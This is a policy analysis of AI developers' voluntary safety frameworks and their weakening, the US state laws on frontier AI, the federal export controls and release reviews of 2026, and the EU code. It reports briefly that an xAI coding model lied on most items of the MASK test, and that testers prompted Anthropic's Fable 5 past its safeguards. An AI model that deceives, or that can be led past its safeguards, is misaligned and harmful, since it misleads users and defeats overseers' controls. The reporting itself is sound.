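According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. By version 2.2 of the policy, the promise was explicit. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 at once, it would try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. For any model of equal or greater capability, the policy said "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

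Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
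|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion; pause training | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| A rival lacks safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own | Anthropic promises only its own, more modest list |
| Thieves backed by a state | Protection required at the highest research threshold | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
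| Reporting to the public | Summaries with each release | Risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Both remaining duties to delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold its own back until it has a strong safety case. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. One careless competitor close behind therefore removes both duties, and Anthropic says it is preparing for exactly that situation.

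Later revisions softened the effect a little. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic had introduced the point in April as a clarification, since nothing had ever stopped it from pausing. But no outsider could show that the company had broken a promise to consider pausing.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain by acting together but any that acted alone would be worse off. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said in its announcement that test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments of the danger, and that the US government had moved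 slowly. Some of the strongest protections may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, a situation that by its own account "has not yet arisen". There were signs, though, that a hard choice was getting closer. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later version 3.0 of its safety framework dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research.

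Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

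Earlier versions of the policy partly support Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause back to the first version. The clause let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault the company for letting people believe that the promise to pause was binding.

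They also write that under the old policy Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections stayed in place. Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have warned the public more credibly than a report can. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and though their first reaction was negative, they came to prefer an honest policy with more disclosure to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

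That defence is fair, but it concedes a good deal about the limits of voluntary promises. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the revision, accepts that Anthropic's reasoning may be partly right and argues that this shows why the decision to stop cannot rest with the firm that gains by continuing. When Popillius disliked the Roman senate's decree about his captives, he had to ask the senate to rescind it, and the senators refused. Anthropic, by contrast, needed the approval of its own board, after consulting a trust it had set up.

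### OpenAI's condition about rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had dealt with the same worry by making its promises conditional. It announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective".

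Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

The promise to acknowledge an adjustment is the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders could notice if OpenAI broke it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, another like it may seem to add little risk, so the condition is easiest to meet when OpenAI would be tempted to make an adjustment. Williams and Freund make a similar objection to Anthropic's old footnote, which they thought would have encouraged the company to play down the risk it was adding.

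If several developers tie their safeguards to those of the least careful one, a single release can weaken safeguards at all of them, even though each company has followed its own framework.

### Three state laws

While developers were loosening these promises, states were writing part of the practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the state bills with one another and with voluntary schemes up to June 2026. Some dates and deadlines come from two later accounts, *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news service The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

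| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed it | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
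| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The laws in California and New York apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above that threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But Anthropic has published a document to comply with the California law, so the estimates probably missed some models. The laws concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

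California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. Neither state requires an audit, but a developer that does not commission one must disclose that. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, and its law also places duties on the auditors.

### Modest bills passed and stronger ones failed

CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Its main example of a failure is California's SB 1047, by the state senator who later wrote SB 53. The bill would have placed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. None of the newer bills that CSIS studied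 in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement.

Milder bills also lost clauses in the legislature. In July 2025, California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53, then removed it before the final vote. New York's bill originally had a similar requirement and whistleblower protections, but lost both. We can see this softening because American legislatures keep their drafts, which is seldom possible with the Roman record.

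The pattern CSIS describes rests on a handful of bills, however, and only one of the strong ones reached a governor's desk. Besides objecting that it went too far, Newsom complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 315 also complicates the pattern, because the audit duty that failed in California and New York survived in Illinois. Perhaps legislators found it easier to go further once two states had passed the basic version.

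CSIS attributes the similarity between the laws and company practice as much to the people involved as to ideas. The same few developers, academics and campaign groups advised on both the state bills and Europe's rules, so the laws are not simply outsiders' judgments of what companies were already doing.

### What became binding

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The law now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a powerful new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks the commitments in its own framework can be fined. Gallagher likewise describes New York's law as a duty to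 publish a framework and follow it.

This is a clear case of voluntary guidance becoming law, and it helps answer whether habit or a ruler makes advice binding, which the Roman evidence left open. The content of the laws came from developers' habits, because legislators could agree to require what the largest companies already did, but nobody could be fined until a legislature had voted.

The legislators required companies to have safety frameworks but let them set the limits. As CSIS describes them, none of the three laws sets a level of biological capability above which a developer must withhold a model. Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release a model above its biological threshold until outside testers have failed to break the safeguards, while another promises to weigh biological risks and take appropriate measures. If both release equally dangerous models with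 equally poor safeguards, only the developer that made the precise promise has clearly broken the law.

A law that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish therefore also gives them a reason to publish less. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Anthropic hoped the law would stop rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge. But SB 53 does not prevent a developer from rewriting its framework, and Gallagher sees no barrier in current law to weakening one. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its own general promise to pause.

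The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Gallagher notes that the White House proposals contained no federal duty to have a safety framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The company said this document would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic gives two further reasons for keeping the documents separate. It wanted the policy to stay focused on the measures it considers most important, and the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in an ordinary sense that differs from the statutory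 definitions.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, sees the separation as a way to get around the law. She says the compliance document is much thinner than the scaling policy. It defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic is legally bound only by vague promises, not by its detailed ones. Anthropic had praised the law for holding companies to their commitments, but then kept its most demanding ones out of the compliance document.

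There is a case for Anthropic keeping its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document. If a company could be fined for missing any goal it published, it would have good reason to publish only goals it was certain to meet. A separate voluntary document lets it set more ambitious ones. The compliance document is also broader in some respects. Anthropic's description of it lists cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had dropped these from its risk categories.

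Because of this separation, the law could do nothing about the February revision. The promise to pause was in the voluntary document, so Anthropic could delete it without changing any text that California could enforce.

### Alleged breaches

Gallagher accuses three other developers of evading or ignoring their frameworks. Her evidence comes from the Midas Project, which campaigns against such lapses, but she reports the companies' replies, and readers can check some of the claims against the documents.

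The accusation with the most direct bearing on SB 53 concerns OpenAI, which released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, after the law had taken effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, that rating calls for safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

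The text supports the critics' reading. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the requirement for a "High" cybersecurity model does not depend on long periods of autonomy. OpenAI may have based its reading on the neighbouring column, which mentions autonomy when describing the risk. But the requirement applies only to large-scale internal use, so a breach would depend on how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model. Whether a breach would also have been illegal depends on whether OpenAI made the same promise in the framework it published under SB 53.

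Google's case depends on which model it was running. On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google commits to new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations covered it. It later added that further tests had confirmed the release was safe. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

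xAI provides the plainest conflict between a company's rule and its conduct, though the case predates the law. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. It said the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding agents, because they act on their own. A later xAI model scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

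Gallagher, writing in the spring of 2026, reports no penalty in any of these cases, and says in her subtitle that "no one is making them" follow their own rules. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, so only California could have acted under a law of this kind. Even a maximum fine would be small for the largest developers. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, which is $1 million about every 27 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, by harming its relations with customers and governments, but there has been no such finding in the cases Gallagher describes.

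From 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to look inside companies, which should make breaches harder to hide. Gallagher objects that any audit is only as demanding as the text the auditor checks. She expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because she thinks the company designed the framework to be easy to meet. She would prefer something like American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards.

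## The US government's voluntary review of new AI models

Even under the new state laws, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2026 federal officials intervened twice. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to take both offline. The White House then asked OpenAI to give its next model only to customers the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed although no law required it to. OpenAI's case is the closest modern parallel to a senate opinion against a proposed law, because officials advised the company against its plan without claiming the legal power to veto it.

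| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing | None |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | None |
| 12 June | Commerce Department puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies | None |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on Anthropic | Commerce can reimpose them |
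| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | None |
| Early August | White House completes a review framework but does not publish it | None |
| 29 September | A Republican objection blocks a Senate bill for mandatory reviews | It would have been binding |

### Testing without a power to block

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and turned it towards standards and national security. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024. The news site The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in spring 2026 to do the same.

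By then CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, some on models that companies never released. Developers often hand over a version with weakened safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards, such as automate a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. But CAISI cannot compel a company to disclose anything or delay a release, and companies can leave the agreements at any time. It also has fewer than 200 staff.

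The Next Web suggests that companies signed partly because the alternative was legislation, since several draft bills would have let CAISI impose conditions on releases. They had also seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The immediate prompt was Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a group of partners, and the White House opposed its plan to enlarge the group.

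### The order of 2 June

Officials argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory a review programme should be. According to Tech Policy Press, some had publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. By the time he signed it on 2 June, officials had cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

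Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified method of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

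Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the model could then stay with those partners, so a company that cooperated at every stage could wait much longer than 30 days to release it publicly.

Section 3(c) bars using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only the powers in its own section. Elsewhere, the order preserves all the authority that agencies already had by law, which included the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

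Lawyers saw early that the programme might not stay optional in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it, including the NSA's benchmarks. The law firm Taft advised developers that taking part might become an industry norm.

### Ten days later, a binding order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and was limited to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

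The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often done this with sales of computer chips to China, but the article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was worried that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

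The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies that tested the release had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which Fable identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own cheapest model, could produce the same demonstration. Because the government has not published its evidence, the public record comes mostly from Anthropic and favours its account on this point.

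Anthropic had already been through the kind of review that the order of 2 June was meant to encourage. Its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), said that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. So the controls were not a penalty for refusing to be tested, and they showed other developers that voluntary testing did not protect a model after its release.

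To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

Anthropic published four commitments to the government at the same time. It would give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious ways to get around its safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry. These resemble the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, except that breaking them could now have consequences. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks,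 report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, according to a letter from him that Reuters saw and DW reported. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken the day before to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

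OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day to about 20 companies. According to the WIRED report *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but its executives could not explain how officials chose whom to approve. They also said that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. OpenAI was therefore going through a process much like the trusted-partner stage of the June order before anyone had written the rules for that stage.

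OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman publicly called it bad news and said the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The request went further than OpenAI's own rules. The company had judged the model to be below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model had found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

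CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company announced a general release on 7 July and released the model on 9 July. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he did not say what they were (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

The advice therefore delayed the public launch by thirteen days and changed the product, but did not stop its release. Most tribunes' vetoes in Rome had a similar effect on bills. Officials forced only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and they used a legal order to do it. The episode does not show whether a company would have abandoned a model altogether because officials advised it to.

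### Deference or fear

OpenAI may have complied because it respected the officials' role, or because it had just seen what they could do to a rival. The timing helps distinguish these explanations, since anything OpenAI did before 12 June cannot have been a response to the export controls.

Much of OpenAI's cooperation began before then. It had been submitting models for testing for about two years. Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* reports that, in the week of the executive order, the company said it would let the government assess its models before release. George Osborne, who runs its work with national governments, said it was right that democratic governments had a big role in how people use the technology. OpenAI also published its own plan for federal oversight. The plan differed from the president's mainly in giving the job to CAISI,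 a civilian body, instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). By late June the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House early in June.

Deference is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI accepted such strict terms. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 customers. Between the early meetings and the launch, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market. When Altman spoke to Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, Fable 5 had been offline for twelve days with no date for its return.

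OpenAI's own explanation also fits the idea that it was weighing the consequences of refusing. It called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which implies that refusing might have led to a slower or less certain release. Because the company openly disliked the terms, its compliance is better evidence of outside pressure than a promise to do something it was already doing would be.

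The model's abilities may also explain the stricter terms. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that it would treat any model of that calibre the same way. Officials may have asked for more once they had seen more of the model. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because tests could not capture every way people might misuse it. If both sides were responding to the model, OpenAI might have accepted some kind of staged release even if nothing had happened to Anthropic.

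OpenAI could also have read the controls as aimed at Anthropic. Just Security mentions speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. If so, a similar order against OpenAI was less likely, but only while OpenAI stayed on good terms with the administration, so it had a reason to agree.

OpenAI probably shared its model out of habit and because it favoured some federal oversight, and accepted customer-by-customer approval mainly because it feared something worse. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company, but the officials who asked for the limited release didn't need to, because their administration had shut down a competitor two weeks earlier.

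A refusal would be more informative, and Meta came closest to one. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was publicly calling on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Meta's case shows that staying out brought public pressure. It doesn't show what would have happened if Meta had defied officials, because Meta had not released a model with abilities like those of Mythos against their wishes.

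### The unpublished framework

The 60 days that Trump had allowed for the voluntary framework ended on 1 August. The following Monday, a White House official said the framework was complete, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* notes that the order classified the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

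Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies attended a meeting in Washington to review the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls that text the current draft and is unsure whether it was final, despite what the official had said. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

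Secrecy may be reasonable for the benchmarks, because a published list of what officials test for could help attackers or let a developer tune a model to pass. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend. The Roman senate's decrees were on file in the treasury, but outsiders are not allowed to read this advice, so they cannot tell whether companies follow it. A company that receives an unwelcome request also has no public text to cite as evidence that officials have asked for too much.

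### What "voluntary" meant

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration has built a licensing system without saying so. Conner accepts that no single step created it, but says the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Conner sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model, and is certain that OpenAI took note.

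Critics with different politics complained that the government was in effect licensing AI models. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who called the use of existing legal powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". They also quote Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former AI adviser to the Trump administration who approved of SB 53's lack of detailed rules. Ball thinks the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules.

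The evidence is strongest on who could use the model. OpenAI said the government had approved its first customers, and Altman made clear in a memo to staff that the company would have preferred another arrangement. On the timing of the release, Smillie reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leaders. An anonymous source told Axios the same. The claim about standards is harder to check because the threshold is secret.

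The evidence doesn't fully support Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests. The White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos in the spring, but there is no public sign that Anthropic refused a request about Fable 5 before launching it. Conner also concedes that the controls may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed similar ones.

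The White House's position was that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6. An official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Section 3(c) of the order supports this position, as do the testing agreements, which companies can leave. OpenAI also described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and no law is known to have barred it from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the official had a reason to deny granting permission whatever had happened in the talks, since admitting it would have contradicted the president's order.

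Altman called the process "very productive" and described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The best evidence for his view is that OpenAI made changes. If government testers found real weaknesses, the company had good reason to take their advice, much as a consul had reason to trust a senate full of former generals. But outsiders don't know what the changes were, so they can't tell whether they made the model safer or only satisfied the officials. Altman was also speaking on the day the model was finally released to the public, and the same officials were due to review the company's next one. Two weeks earlier, when the model was still restricted, the company had sounded less positive.

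These descriptions are largely compatible. Altman could find the review useful even if OpenAI had little choice about it, and the White House could be right that the law required no permission while companies behaved as if it did. The narrower disagreement is about the word "licensing". Under a licensing system, releasing a model without permission is illegal. The administration instead had the power to withdraw a model after release, at least from foreign users, by private letter. A company confident in its safeguards could still risk releasing a model without asking. But if it expects the administration to withdraw the model, asking first is sensible, and the effect is close to that of a licence.

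The critics' concern about abuse applies whether or not the review is called voluntary. Officials published no criteria for approving customers and no way to appeal. Conner gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a president makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart. In the other, a president lets through a model from a company in which his family has invested while holding back a competitor's. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened. Such favoritism would be harder for an adviser bound by published rules.

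The administration's approach had meanwhile changed considerably. Trump had earlier scrapped Biden's requirement that companies share safety test results with the government, which Republicans had regarded as overreach. According to a source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the export controls might have been avoidable if government and industry had agreed beforehand on how to grade the severity of a method for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the controls.

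### Releases since September

If officials' requests had become binding in practice, later releases should look like GPT-5.6's. The evidence since September is mixed. On 3 September OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The rollout resembles the June preview, but companies also stage releases for their own reasons, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the government requested it.

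Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This went further than the thirteen-day delay in the summer, and OpenAI presented it as its own choice. A company can evidently hold back a model voluntarily, at least for a time, without a visible push from the government.

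On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invited organisations that wanted the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through its own verification programmes. In June, by contrast, Anthropic needed the government's approval to restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American users.

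Officials may have stepped back, or companies may now finish the government's review before they announce anything. Altman expected the latter when he predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother". A smooth review would leave little public trace while the framework stays secret, just as a bill that a Roman proposer quietly dropped left none. The number of public disputes is therefore a poor measure of officials' influence.

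### The bill that would have made reviews mandatory

Congress could have settled the argument over the word "voluntary" by making reviews a legal duty. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws, so strengthening federal power this way might have ended the state requirements for published frameworks. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

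On the day six companies signed the accord at the White House, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory reviews. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no member objects, so one senator can block that route, much as a single tribune could stop a vote in Rome. The bill can still pass by the ordinary procedure if its supporters find the time and votes. Warner promised to keep pushing it, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

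Some of those with the most reason to distrust the administration wanted it to have formal power over releases. On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute made the process transparent, fair and clear. Conner likewise asks Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would let officials stop a release outright, which they did not do to GPT-5.6, but it would require them to give reasons and allow the company to challenge the decision.

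## The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has roughly what Anthropic and Conner wanted from Congress, a statute that sets out in advance when officials may restrict a model. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps these companies meet their duties under the Act, which still apply to companies that don't sign it.

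### How the code fits into the Act

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider, meaning a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the material it trained the model on. Article 55 adds duties for the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. They must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the buildings and machines that house it.

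These duties leave a lot of detail open, such as how much testing is enough. Under Article 56, the AI Office, which oversees these models within the European Commission (the EU's executive), encourages the drafting of codes to supply that detail. Under Recital 117, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready in time, which gave the drafters a reason to finish. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline but before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

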